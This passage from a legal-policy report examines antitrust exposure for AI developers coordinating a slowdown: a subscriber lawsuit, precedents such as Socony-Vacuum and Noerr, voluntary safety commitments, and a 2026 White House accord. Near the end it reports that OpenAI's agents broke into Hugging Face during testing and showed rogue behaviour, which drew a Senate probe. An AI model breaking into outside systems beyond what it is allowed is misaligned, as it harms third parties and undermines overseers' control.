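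A September ruling in another court shows how a claim can fail for this reason. Penske Media, which publishes Rolling Stone and Variety, argued that Google had agreed to send it readers in return for free use of its articles. Judge Amit Mehta dismissed the suit, writing that "an expectation is not an agreement", according to TheWrap's *Penske Media Lawsuit Against Google for AI Search Summaries of Articles Dismissed*. He noted that Penske had described no communications in which the two sides negotiated or discussed such a deal, according to Search Engine Journal's *Judge Acknowledges Publisher Harm But Dismisses Google Antitrust Claims*. By the same reasoning, AI executives who merely expect one another to slow down have not made an agreement, though the ruling does not bind a judge in California and concerned a supposed deal between a publisher and a search engine.

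The alleged private meetings are therefore probably more important than the essay and the replies. A judge could find an agreement plausible if the complaint describes who met, when, and what they said about the speed of development. If it describes only meetings about safety, the companies may have been discussing attacks or testing methods, which rivals can usually do lawfully. Hetzscholdt's post makes a similar point and adds that SpaceXAI appears less connected to the working group than the other three companies.

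If the claim survives, the subscribers can demand internal documents. Emails, meeting notes and release schedules could show whether any company changed its plans because of what a rival had promised. Producing these documents is expensive, and companies sometimes settle weak cases to avoid the cost. That was one of the Court's reasons for the stricter test in Twombly. The companies' lawyers might also be more cautious about lawful safety talks while the case continues, because the companies might have to hand over such records.

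### Injury before any proven delay

Rivals can break antitrust law just by making an agreement, but a customer who sues for damages must also have lost something. In Atlantic Richfield v. USA Petroleum (1990), the US Supreme Court held that a private plaintiff can recover only for a loss that comes from reduced competition, even when the conduct is per se (automatically) illegal.

The subscribers meet part of this requirement easily. They buy the product directly, and slower improvement caused by rivals no longer competing is the kind of harm antitrust law exists to prevent. Penske had more difficulty because Judge Mehta did not accept that publishers took part in the market for search services.

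The subscribers will find it much harder to show that they have already lost anything. They sued six days after the alleged agreement, and no one has shown that it delayed any model. If an agreement made in autumn delays a better model from the following March to June, subscribers lose three months' use of it, but in January they have not yet lost anything. Federal law allows a court to order companies to stop when a loss is only threatened, so the subscribers could seek such an order sooner than they could recover damages.

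A delay would not prove the subscribers' case either, because they would have to show that the agreement caused it. After Florida asked a court in September to restrict OpenAI's work, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. If OpenAI's next model is late, the company can blame that pause. The subscribers accept that each company may pause on its own, so they would have to separate the effect of OpenAI's own decision from that of any promise to its rivals.

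Another suit by AI subscribers, which is not an antitrust case, alleges a more concrete loss. Two customers say that Anthropic advertised its Claude Max plans as offering 5 or 20 times more usage than a cheaper plan, although weekly caps made the real difference smaller. In November a magistrate judge in San Francisco allowed several of their claims to proceed, including deceptive advertising and breach of contract, as NDTV's *Anthropic Must Face Lawsuit Over Claude Subscription Marketing* reports. Those customers can compare the usage they received with the usage advertised, while the Buist plaintiffs have to compare today's models with models that might have existed.

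### Damages and the size of the exposure

To calculate damages, an economist would estimate what the companies would have released without the agreement and when, and how much more subscribers would have received for their money. Each estimate is uncertain because training runs fail, companies miss their own deadlines, and a model that scores higher on a test may make little difference to someone who uses it to write emails.

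Suppose, for illustration, that 10 million subscribers each pay $20 a month for 12 months, or $2.4 billion in total. If a slowdown removes 5 per cent of the subscriptions' value, the subscribers lose $120 million. Successful private plaintiffs in federal antitrust cases receive treble damages, so the companies would owe $360 million if they lost. Each additional percentage point of lost value would add $72 million after trebling, and a longer slowdown would also increase the total.

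Each subscriber in the example loses only $12 and could recover $36 after trebling. Hardly anyone would hire a lawyer for that amount, so the companies' exposure depends on whether the judge lets the subscribers sue as a class. For that, the subscribers would need to prove injury and loss with evidence that applies to the whole group. The companies could object that the class covers four different services, and that a programmer may depend on the latest model while another subscriber barely notices it. The subscribers could answer that everyone who paid for a service received the same slower improvement.

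Under federal antitrust law, each member of a conspiracy can be liable for the whole loss, whatever its market share, and the Supreme Court held in Texas Industries v. Radcliff Materials (1981) that a company that pays cannot make the others contribute. If SpaceXAI had 5 per cent of the subscribers in the example, its own customers' losses would come to $18 million after trebling, but it could have to pay the full $360 million. A small company that posts a few words of support for a rival's plan therefore takes on much the same risk as a large one.

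### The case up to December 2026

The four companies did not immediately respond to the Associated Press's request for comment the day after the filing, Huamani reports. Press reports up to December 2026 mention no answer to the allegations, no motion to dismiss and no ruling on whether the companies made an agreement. If the companies seek dismissal, they will probably argue that they made no agreement, that no subscriber has lost anything, and that the law protects their appeals to government.

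The dispute so far has mostly been about SpaceXAI's attempt to leave the joint case and invoke arbitration. In arbitration a private decision-maker replaces the court. Companies often use it to make customers bring their claims one at a time, and few customers would do that for $36. *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit* (Koenig, 2026) reports that the subscribers urged the judge on 27 October to reject SpaceXAI's request. The judge then refused to separate SpaceXAI from the case, as *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported on 16 November.

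Plaintiffs who avoid arbitration may still lose their antitrust claim. In a different case, ChatGPT users accused Microsoft of undermining OpenAI by making it use only Microsoft's cloud computing. A federal judge in California refused to send their claims to arbitration but dismissed the antitrust claim, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*. That claim concerned a company and its supplier, so its dismissal is weak evidence of how a court would treat an alleged agreement between rivals.

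### Lawsuits that ask for a slowdown

Other plaintiffs want the courts to impose the restraint that the Buist plaintiffs oppose. On 12 November four nonprofit groups, including Public Citizen and Heat Initiative, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in a state court in San Francisco. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. They rely on California's unfair competition law, which also covers unlawful business practices unrelated to cartels. They say the companies endanger public health and interfere with the use of computer systems.

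States have brought narrower cases against OpenAI. Florida has asked a court to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight, and that request was still pending in mid-November, Hindustan Times reports. Eight other states sued in October over harm to ChatGPT users. They want the court to bar OpenAI from developing self-improving AI unless the company can ensure that the AI follows human values.

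The nonprofits quote the executives' warnings about catastrophe to show that the companies are endangering the public. The Buist plaintiffs use Amodei's warning, and his rivals' agreement with it, to show that the companies conspired. An executive's public warning can therefore be evidence in both kinds of lawsuit. The remedies differ too, since a company that a judge orders to stop does not need an agreement with its rivals.

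## Whether government encouragement makes coordination lawful

Under the government mediation that Amodei asked for, an official would be present at the companies' discussions. An official's presence or approval does not protect the companies from antitrust liability, mainly because of United States v. Socony-Vacuum, a 1940 Supreme Court case about surplus petrol.

### The oil companies' buying programme

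In the early 1930s, American refiners made more petrol than they could sell at a profit. The discovery of a huge oil field in East Texas had at one point cut the price of crude oil to 10 or 15 cents a barrel. Small refiners with little storage had to sell their surplus, known as "distress gasoline", at whatever price they could get. In 1933, Congress passed the National Industrial Recovery Act, which let industries operate under codes that were exempt from antitrust law if the President approved them. The Secretary of the Interior ran the oil code and approved four programmes under which large oil companies bought the surplus.

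Prices stayed low, and in July 1934 the Secretary wrote to Charles Arnott, a vice-president of Socony-Vacuum, authorising him to set up local committees to end price wars and "stabilize the price level". In March 1935 the large companies began a new buying programme without going through the code. Each took one or more small refiners as its "dancing partner" and bought their surplus, which kept cheap petrol off the open market. The companies signed no contracts with one another and set no penalties, but they bought 757 railway tank cars of petrol in the first month.

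Officials knew a good deal about this. The Petroleum Administrative Board, which advised the Secretary, worked closely with Arnott's committees. In April 1935 it demanded that one of its representatives attend every stabilisation meeting. In May it called Arnott in to explain, and he described the buying programme in general terms. One of the board's representatives testified that Arnott did not ask for approval and that nobody gave or refused it. The companies offered to prove that six days later the board's chairman asked Arnott to do the same for refiners in Pennsylvania.

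A jury convicted the companies of fixing prices. An appeals court ordered a new trial, but the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision. Congress had provided one way to obtain immunity, which was the President's approval, and the companies had not obtained it. Officials who "winked at" the programme could not grant immunity themselves, because "virtual volunteers" would then be making national policy in place of Congress. The Court considered it irrelevant that the programme served the government's own goals, or that Congress could have authorised the same methods.

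AI companies could try to distinguish the case by pointing out that they have not ignored any approval procedure, because Congress has not created one for slowdowns. This would probably not help, because the Court's reasoning requires specific authority from Congress, and without a procedure there is less authority.

The Court also noted that even a proper approval would have lapsed when the Recovery Act expired in June 1935, while the companies kept buying well into 1936. It treated a continuing conspiracy as renewed each day, so a slowdown that started with valid permission could become illegal if companies continued it after the permission expired.

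### Asking the government to act

Companies may jointly ask the government to restrict competition, even if they hope to profit. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Eastern R. Conf. v. Noerr Motors* (1961), 41 Pennsylvania truck operators and their trade association sued 24 railroads that competed with truckers for long-distance freight. The railroads had run a publicity campaign against trucking, partly with propaganda made to look spontaneous. After the campaign, Pennsylvania's governor vetoed a bill that would have let trucks carry heavier loads, according to Middle Tennessee State University's First Amendment encyclopedia.

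The Court ruled unanimously for the railroads, because the Constitution protects the right to petition the government and because the governor, not the railroads, had vetoed the bill. The Court made an exception for a "sham", in which a company uses a government process to harm a rival without caring about the outcome, for example by filing a string of baseless lawsuits.

United Mine Workers v. Pennington (1965) applied the rule to lobbying of executive officials. A small coal company claimed that the miners' union and the large coal producers had conspired to drive small mines out of business, partly by persuading the Secretary of Labor to set a high minimum wage for companies that sold coal to a federal power authority. The U.S. Supreme Court held that joint efforts to influence public officials do not violate antitrust law. It did not extend that protection to the alleged agreement between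 the union and the large producers on wages that the union would impose on small producers.

Koenig reported in October that AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. The Noerr rule protects that request, even if the companies want to entrench themselves, but it would not protect an agreement to start slowing down while they waited for an answer.

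The companies also could not slow down together to pressure Congress. In FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association (1990), lawyers in Washington who defended poor clients refused new cases until the city raised their fees, which it soon did. The lawyers said they were petitioning the government. The Supreme Court held that they had restrained trade themselves to obtain a law, unlike the railroads, which had asked for a law that would restrain trade.

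An official appointment does not turn business conduct into petitioning either. During the Second World War, Canada made a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide its sole buyer of vanadium, a metal used in steel. A rival claimed the subsidiary had used this position to shut it out of the market. In Continental Ore v. Union Carbide (1962), the Supreme Court refused to apply the Noerr rule because the subsidiary was not trying to obtain or enforce any law. A developer that an official picked to organise a slowdown would face the same objection.

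### Private safety standards

AI companies might argue that writing a common safety standard is a form of petitioning, since governments often turn industry standards into law. The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988) limits that argument. The case concerned the National Electrical Code, a set of wiring rules that the private National Fire Protection Association publishes and many state and local governments adopt. The association was due to vote on approving plastic conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires. Makers of steel conduit recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which lost 394 to 390.

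The U.S. Supreme Court denied the steel companies immunity, even though they had followed the association's rules and argued that influencing the code was the best way to influence the governments that would adopt it. Because they had an economic interest in the outcome and had helped make the decision, they could be held liable for the effect that the standard had "of its own force in the marketplace". For example, a builder might avoid plastic conduit because the code did not list it, even if the local government had not adopted the code. The Court also held that complying with an association's rules is no defence if the rules do not stop interested members from biasing the result.

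Companies are better protected when a government decides whether a standard takes effect. A&O Shearman's *Sixth Circuit applies Noerr-Pennington to private standard setting organization* describes a case in which competitors influenced a private body's standard and the body then tried to influence state regulators. The regulators decided whether to approve the standard, and the appeals court applied the Noerr rule. AI developers could therefore draft limits on training and submit them to a legislature or regulator with relatively little risk. The risk grows if they agree to follow the draft in the meantime, because it would then affect customers without a government decision.

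### State policy and state supervision

A US state may replace competition with its own regulation. In Parker v. Brown (1943), California made raisin growers hand over much of their crop under a programme to support prices. The Supreme Court upheld the programme because Congress had not intended the Sherman Act to restrain the states. It added that a state cannot simply give private companies permission to break the Act.

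In California Retail Liquor Dealers Association v. Midcal Aluminum (1980), the Supreme Court held that private conduct is immune from antitrust law only if the state has clearly stated a policy of replacing competition and actively supervises what the companies do. California required wine producers to file resale prices with the state and required wholesalers to charge them. The state's policy was clear, but its officials neither set the prices nor checked whether they were reasonable, so the pricing system was not immune.

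To meet this test, a state that approved an AI slowdown would need officials who reviewed the substance of each limit and could change or reject it. An unused power to review is not enough. The officials would also need to be independent of the industry. In North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC (2015), a state board made up mostly of practising dentists had told non-dentists to stop offering teeth whitening. The Court required supervision of the board itself because its members were competing with the people they were excluding. A state AI board run by developers' employees would need supervision for the same reason, so the requirement is a modest safeguard against regulatory capture.

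The state action doctrine protects conduct under state policy, so a federal official's approval does not provide that protection. It is also unclear how far one state's policy could reach. The California raisin programme covered a crop grown in the state, although growers sold most of it elsewhere. An AI slowdown would have to cover data centres in several states, and other states might object that California was regulating their economies.

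### Federal regulation that displaces antitrust law

Federal regulation can block an antitrust claim even if Congress never wrote an exemption. In Credit Suisse v. Billing (2007), investors accused ten leading investment banks of conspiring over shares in companies that were going public. They said the banks made buyers pay inflated commissions, take less attractive shares, or promise to buy more shares later at higher prices. The Supreme Court ordered the claims dismissed because antitrust law was "clearly incompatible" with securities law in this setting. It considered four points:

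1. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had the authority to regulate the conduct.
2. It had used that authority.
3. Applying both sets of laws risked giving the banks conflicting instructions.
4. The conduct lay at the centre of what securities law regulates.

The third point mattered because banks have to cooperate to sell new shares, and only a fine line separates permitted from forbidden cooperation. Juries in different cities might draw that line in different places, and banks might then avoid cooperation that the SEC allows. The Court reached this result even though it assumed that the SEC disapproved of the alleged conduct and would continue to do so. The banks therefore did not need an official's approval, which had not been enough to protect the oil companies. Both outcomes depended on the authority that Congress had given to a regulator.

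This doctrine could protect AI companies only if Congress gave an agency authority over how fast they train or release models and the agency used it. An agency that only tested models would be a weak basis for immunity, since developers can submit to tests without agreeing to slow down. Congress can also rule out implied immunity by stating in the law that antitrust still applies, as the Court found it had done for telephone companies in the 1996 Telecommunications Act (Verizon v. Trinko, 2004). Without such a clause, it is hard to predict whether courts would find immunity under a new AI regulator, because the SEC had already regulated share offerings in detail for decades when the banks won immunity.

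### The carmakers' deal with California

In July 2019, fifty years after American carmakers settled the case over exhaust devices, Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen announced that they would follow California's emissions limits. The Justice Department then investigated them for agreeing to pollute less. The Washington Examiner's *Justice Department puts the brakes on investigation of automakers* describes the limits as closer to the Obama-era standards that the Trump administration was trying to roll back.

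The U.S. Department of Justice (2020) later explained its investigation in a letter to Senator Sheldon Whitehouse. In August 2019, its staff read press reports and the companies' announcement, which all four carmakers had signed in a single signature block under terms that included the words "we all agree". The department suspected that the carmakers had made an agreement with one another. It sent them formal demands for information late that year, according to BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. closes antitrust probe of automakers over emissions deal*.

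The department found that each company had agreed separately with California. It closed the investigation in February 2020 without finding a violation, as the Associated Press' *Feds End CA-Auto Antitrust Probe* reported. In its letter, the department maintained that an agreement among the four could have been a violation even if California had taken part. It cited Socony-Vacuum and wrote that the state's involvement could have protected the carmakers only through the Noerr rule or the doctrine on state policy. It also quoted the Supreme Court's warning against casting a "gauzy cloak of state involvement" over private anticompetitive conduct.

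Democrats suspected that the administration was retaliating against the carmakers for siding with California, and the state's governor, Gavin Newsom, called the charges a sham. The department denied political interference and wrote that declining to investigate because a goal was popular would have been political. Whatever its motive, the department investigated four companies for about six months over a deal that a state government wanted. AI companies that made a similar deal with a state could face the same treatment from a federal administration that opposed it.

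The carmakers' experience suggests that AI companies should make separate commitments to the government and avoid promises to one another. But separate documents might not be enough, because a court could still find a single plan behind them, as in Interstate Circuit. A carmaker could plausibly want a settled set of rules in California whatever its rivals did. An AI developer would have more trouble claiming that it wanted to slow down whatever its rivals did if it had declared that slowing down alone would accomplish little. A clause that released the developer whenever a rival sped up would make the separate commitments look even more like one plan. The department's conclusion about the carmakers gives little legal guidance on this point, because no court reviewed it.

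### Four ways officials might take part in a slowdown

Suppose three frontier AI developers agree to cap the computing power of every training run for six months. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* lists computing power among the things Amodei suggested limiting, along with the structure of training runs and the use of AI to improve AI. The developers' legal protection would depend on what the government did.

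**If an official suggests the cap**, the developers gain no immunity. Arnott had none, even though a cabinet member had sent him a letter asking him to stabilise prices, which is more than most officials would put in writing. An offer to talk is weaker encouragement than that letter. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, said that anyone at a frontier laboratory with a concern "would get a meeting", according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*.

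Encouragement has some practical value because federal prosecutors are less likely to bring a case against something their own government proposed. If the responsible official had also told the developers that the cap was lawful, the developers could argue that convicting them for relying on that assurance would be unfair. Courts accept this defence only in narrow circumstances, and an official who calls a slowdown desirable has not said that it is legal. The defence would also do little against claims by customers or state attorneys general.

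The law is less settled when the suggestion comes with a threat, for instance that a developer will lose its government contracts unless it accepts the cap. The developer could argue that it gave in to the government and never agreed with its rivals. To make this convincing, it would have to show that it would have accepted the cap whatever its rivals did.

**An official attends the meeting.** Attendance does not protect the agreement either, since officials' knowledge of the buying programme did not protect the oil companies. A state official's attendance also does not meet Midcal's supervision requirement unless the official reviews the cap and has the power to reject it. An official could testify in the developers' favour if they discussed only cyberattacks and a plaintiff later accused them of discussing release dates, but could also testify against them if they agreed on a cap.

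The Noerr rule protects any joint request the developers make to the official. How courts would treat a meeting that combined lobbying with bargaining is harder to predict. To propose a cap to the government, the developers would first have to find a figure that all three could support, and in doing so they might reveal their training plans. Under Allied Tube, judges look at the source, context and nature of the restraint, so much would depend on the facts of each case. The developers would be in a stronger position if they recorded the figure only as a proposal and each kept training as it had planned.

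**The government signs the agreement.** A federal official's signature shows support for the cap, but it protects the developers only if Congress has authorised the official to grant antitrust immunity. In Otter Tail Power v. United States (1973), an electricity company defended restrictive terms in its contracts partly on the ground that a federal agency had signed them. The Supreme Court said that government contracting officers have no power to grant immunity from the Sherman Act. The President's signature would raise the same question of whether Congress had authorised the immunity.

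If a state signed, the developers would still need a clear state policy and active supervision. The state's legislature could supply the policy, but the Supreme Court has left open whether a governor can act for the state in the same way. In either case, three separate agreements with the government would be easier to defend than one document in which the developers also made promises to one another.

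**A statute requires the cap.** This gives the strongest protection. Felstead calls it the cleanest solution, though in June 2026 he considered it the least likely in the near term. The developers would be obeying the law rather than an agreement, as in the mandatory version of Alaga and Schuett's scheme. The Supreme Court reasoned similarly about rent control in Fisher v. City of Berkeley (1986). Landlords who all charged no more than the city's maximum had not agreed to fix rents, because the city had set the limit and they had to obey it.

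The protection covers only what the statute requires. If the statute imposed a six-month cap and the developers agreed to keep it for nine months, they would have no protection for the last three. A state law that required developers to choose the cap themselves would resemble California's wine scheme, in which private companies set the prices and the state enforced them. Congress could let developers choose the cap, because it can override its own antitrust laws, but courts read exemptions narrowly and would expect this one to be clear.

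A statute that set a goal but left the method open would be a harder case. It might, for instance, prohibit the release of any model that could help someone build a biological weapon. The developers might decide that a common cap was the safest way to comply. A plaintiff could reply that the law did not require them to agree, because each developer could have complied by withholding its own dangerous models.

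## Safety commitments that companies make to governments

Congress has not passed a law limiting how fast companies develop AI, so the federal government has relied mainly on companies' voluntary public commitments. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that such commitments let companies try different ways of reaching the same goal and can work across countries with different legal systems. But companies face no penalty for breaking them, and a company can sign one without changing its behavior.

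### How a government obtains a promise

Officials cannot order a company to sign, but they can offer good publicity and a say in the wording, and they can warn that regulation may follow if the company refuses. The resulting texts tend to be short and general. The promises that the White House obtained in 2023 fill three pages. One was a general promise to protect children, and Wang and colleagues could not tell from its wording how much protection would satisfy it.

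Each company reports on its own compliance unless the text of the commitment assigns someone else to check. A company that breaks its promise mainly risks its reputation, though officials may also become more willing to regulate it. If the promise misled customers, the company may also face FTC action for deceptive business practices or a lawsuit from customers, such as the one Anthropic's subscribers brought over its advertised usage limits. Vague promises are hard to enforce this way because it is difficult to prove that a company broke them.

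### Separate promises and common promises

Suppose the White House wants developers to let outsiders test each new model for a month before release. It could ask each developer for a separate letter, or ask all of them to sign one document.

Developer A, if it commits in a separate letter, owes the government the test whether or not developer B has made the same promise. When both sign a common document instead, each knows what the other has accepted and that both will face the same delay. This would reassure companies in a race, because neither would expect to lose a month to the other. But a document that gives rivals this assurance is also strong evidence of an agreement between them, which is partly why the Justice Department was suspicious of the joint announcement by the four carmakers that sided with California.

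A shared promise is not illegal in itself. Developers give up very little competition if they jointly promise to guard their systems against hackers, but they restrict output if they jointly promise to hold back every new model for a month. The form of a promise therefore matters most when the promise concerns the timing of training or release.

### The White House and Seoul commitments

Seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made eight commitments to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised to:

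1. test their models for dangers such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks;
2. share information about risks with governments and one another;
3. protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy;
4. reward outsiders who report faults;
5. label audio and images made by AI;
6. publish what their models can and cannot do;
7. study risks to society;
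8. use AI on problems such as climate change and cancer.

None of these promises limited the pace of development. Some called for rivals to cooperate, but only on sharing information and on technical standards for labelling, which carry relatively little antitrust risk.

The first version of the commitments covered only models more powerful than the industry's best at the time, so a company that trailed the leaders might never have had to do anything. In September the White House changed the test to models more powerful than the company's own best. President Trump later rescinded his predecessor's executive order on AI, but nobody withdrew the commitments. The companies had said they would keep them until regulations on the same issues took effect, and Congress has not passed any.

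The Seoul commitments, made at an international summit in May 2024, went further than earlier ones. Sixteen companies from several countries each promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds beyond which they would consider a model's risks intolerable. In the extreme case, a company would not develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds. Several companies have since published frameworks, and the Frontier Model Forum has issued technical reports on how to implement them.

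In the Seoul text, companies made a common promise that could restrict output, but each company set its own thresholds. If developer A's model crossed A's threshold, developer B could continue its work. In Alaga and Schuett's pausing scheme, B would have to stop too. Setting thresholds independently lowers the antitrust risk, but it also lets a company move a threshold when keeping to it becomes expensive.

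### Testing agreements and the June 2026 order

In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum with the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The memorandums let the institute test the companies' models directly, and the government widened these arrangements in May 2026. Each company made its promise separately, and the arrangement has a further legal advantage because the institute can examine an unreleased model without showing it to a rival, whereas companies that test one another's models may learn about each other's plans. However, testing does not give the institute the power to stop a release.

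Trump added a voluntary review of AI models in an executive order of 2 June 2026. The review can take place up to 30 days before a model's public release, according to the blog post *artificial intelligence policy* (2026). The order focused on cybersecurity and national security, and directed the National Security Agency to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities. The White House had cancelled a signing ceremony on 21 May, reportedly after David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, warned him about the voluntary review.

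A developer that waited for the review's results might release its model up to a month later. If every developer waited, each new model would be delayed briefly without rivals promising each other anything. But the review is voluntary, so a developer could skip it when a competitor was about to release something better. Classified tests also make it hard for customers to know how a model performed.

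### Political leaders' responses to the call for a slowdown

When the companies' leaders called for a slower pace on 12 September, Trump led the opposition. Two days later he dismissed efforts to limit the technology as a "conspiracy" (ABC News, *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation*, 2026). Vice President JD Vance expressed caution, and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, largely deferred to the White House. Johnson told CNN that he wanted a "partnership" with AI companies (Gold and Wu, *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, 2026). With the President opposed, the companies were unlikely to get the government mediation that Amodei had asked for.

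Democrats wanted a stronger response. House Democrats met privately about AI on 15 September, and Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, arranged an expert briefing for his colleagues the next day. He had already announced a bill to pause advanced AI development until a regulator had set safety rules. Senator Jon Ossoff, who was running for re-election in Georgia, also called for sweeping action.

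Some Republicans doubted that Congress could act. Senator Rick Scott pointed out that it had not even passed a budget and asked, "So you think we're going to get AI done?" The companies disagreed about legislation. OpenAI was the strongest supporter of bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee, while Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups worried that the talks would let the industry police itself.

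### The White House accord

Trump obtained a common promise from the companies on safety controls, but not on speed. On 29 September, he and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the term he has adopted for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the executives as Amodei, Musk, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia.

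Each company promised four layers of controls and audits, whose text Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes at length:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensures that they do not hack other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
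4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The third layer is probably the most valuable, because developers otherwise do much of their own safety testing. But Kumari's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not establish a common auditor or require a particular testing method. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor and method. An auditor who checks whether controls work as intended could also approve weak controls that work as designed. Amodei's September proposal to give outside evaluators the same access as employees would let them see much more.

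The accord has no legal force as regulation. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. The signatories committed to the measures but accepted that it might later make sense to turn them into law. Someone harmed by an AI system might still cite the accord in court as evidence of what a careful developer does, particularly against a company that signed it.

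Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks presented it as a success and said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei's description seems closer to the text, which covers much of what he wanted from outside evaluation but leaves out the limits he wanted on the pace of progress.

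The document's other title, "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", would make it hard for the companies to claim that they had acted separately. This matters little for the four layers, since each company carries them out itself and can still release models when it likes. More risk comes from the promise to meet regularly and "establish standards and best practices", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

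The companies would face a much higher legal risk if they used these meetings to agree that none of them would release a model until everyone's monitoring was ready. Trump's signature on the accord would not protect them without authority from Congress.

### Whether companies keep their promises

Wang and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence, although it covers only the 2023 commitments and ends in December 2024. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had outsiders test its models. They searched the public documents of all 16 companies and gave a company one point for each question where its own disclosures showed that it had done what it promised. Two researchers independently scored every company and agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

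The average score was 53 per cent. xAI had not signed the 2023 commitments, but the other five companies behind the 2026 accord had.

| Company | Share of the 30 questions satisfied |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83.3% |
| Anthropic | 80.0% |
| Google | 76.7% |
| Meta | 66.7% |
| Nvidia | 50.0% |
| Average of all 16 companies | 53.3% |

The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17 per cent. Eleven of them, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero. The paper also gives this average as 22.9 per cent, but that is impossible if eleven companies scored zero and none scored above 66.7 per cent. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, through their testing agreements.

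A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company kept its promise, which does not prove that the company broke it. The companies had not promised to publish most of this information, and they have good reason to keep some security measures secret.

Other scores are probably too generous. Most companies scored well on labelling AI-generated audio and images, but many of them had nothing to label because they did not make models that generate either. Meta received the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents some abuse from being detected.

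The scores also cannot show whether the promises changed what companies did. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74 per cent and the other ten companies 41 per cent, but the members may have cared more about safety or had more money to spend on it. All 16 companies published their models' capabilities, which they would want to do anyway to attract customers. A developer that slowed down would lose customers, so a voluntary promise to slow down would probably be harder to keep than most of the promises in the study.

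Wang and colleagues recommend more precise promises, adapted to each company's business, and a public report after six months on what each company has done. This would make broken promises easier to detect. But if a promise concerned training or release, rivals could also learn from the reports whether everyone was holding back, so officials would need to keep commercial plans out of the reports.

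A company can also withdraw its promise. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that Anthropic removed that pledge in February 2026 and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new condition makes commercial sense, but it means the promise no longer applies when competition is closest, which may be when the company is most tempted to cut corners.

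On 30 November, Amodei said that Anthropic would delay pretraining, the first main stage of training, for a new model by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. He called this a substantial delay in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The announcement is some evidence that companies will give up time for safety, but Anthropic chose the length of the delay itself, and no rival or official could have enforced one.

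### How Congress questions the companies

Congress can investigate companies that have made no commitments to it, but it has often preferred private discussion. In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held nine closed "AI Insight Forums" at which technology executives spoke to senators. In 2024 a bipartisan group he had formed recommended that the country spend at least $32 billion on AI and safeguards over three years, but Congress did little to act on this. A separate House report, which the House Science Committee (2026) summarised for a January hearing, contained 89 recommendations.

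*The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) argues that the secrecy helped defeat several AI bills because the press and public did not understand the need for them. Schumer instead blamed Republicans for abandoning the negotiations, and the paper offers little evidence that secrecy was decisive. Closed meetings also have a disadvantage when competitors attend together. The Noerr rule protects their joint requests to senators, but without a public record they may struggle to prove that they discussed nothing else.

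Lawmakers became more confrontational after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who led a subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation with a letter to Sam Altman on 9 September. He said OpenAI was "reckless" to continue testing after detecting rogue behaviour, and accused the company of redacting important details from its account. He asked for documents and answers to 16 questions by 1 October, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*.

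Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies immediate access to the information they needed to assess its models. OpenAI responded to the senators' inquiries by saying it had investigated the incident thoroughly and published a detailed report, according to Boston 25 News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*.

Congress can force a company to testify or produce documents with a subpoena, but not with a letter. Democrats won both chambers in the November midterm elections and will gain the power to issue subpoenas when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027 (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*).

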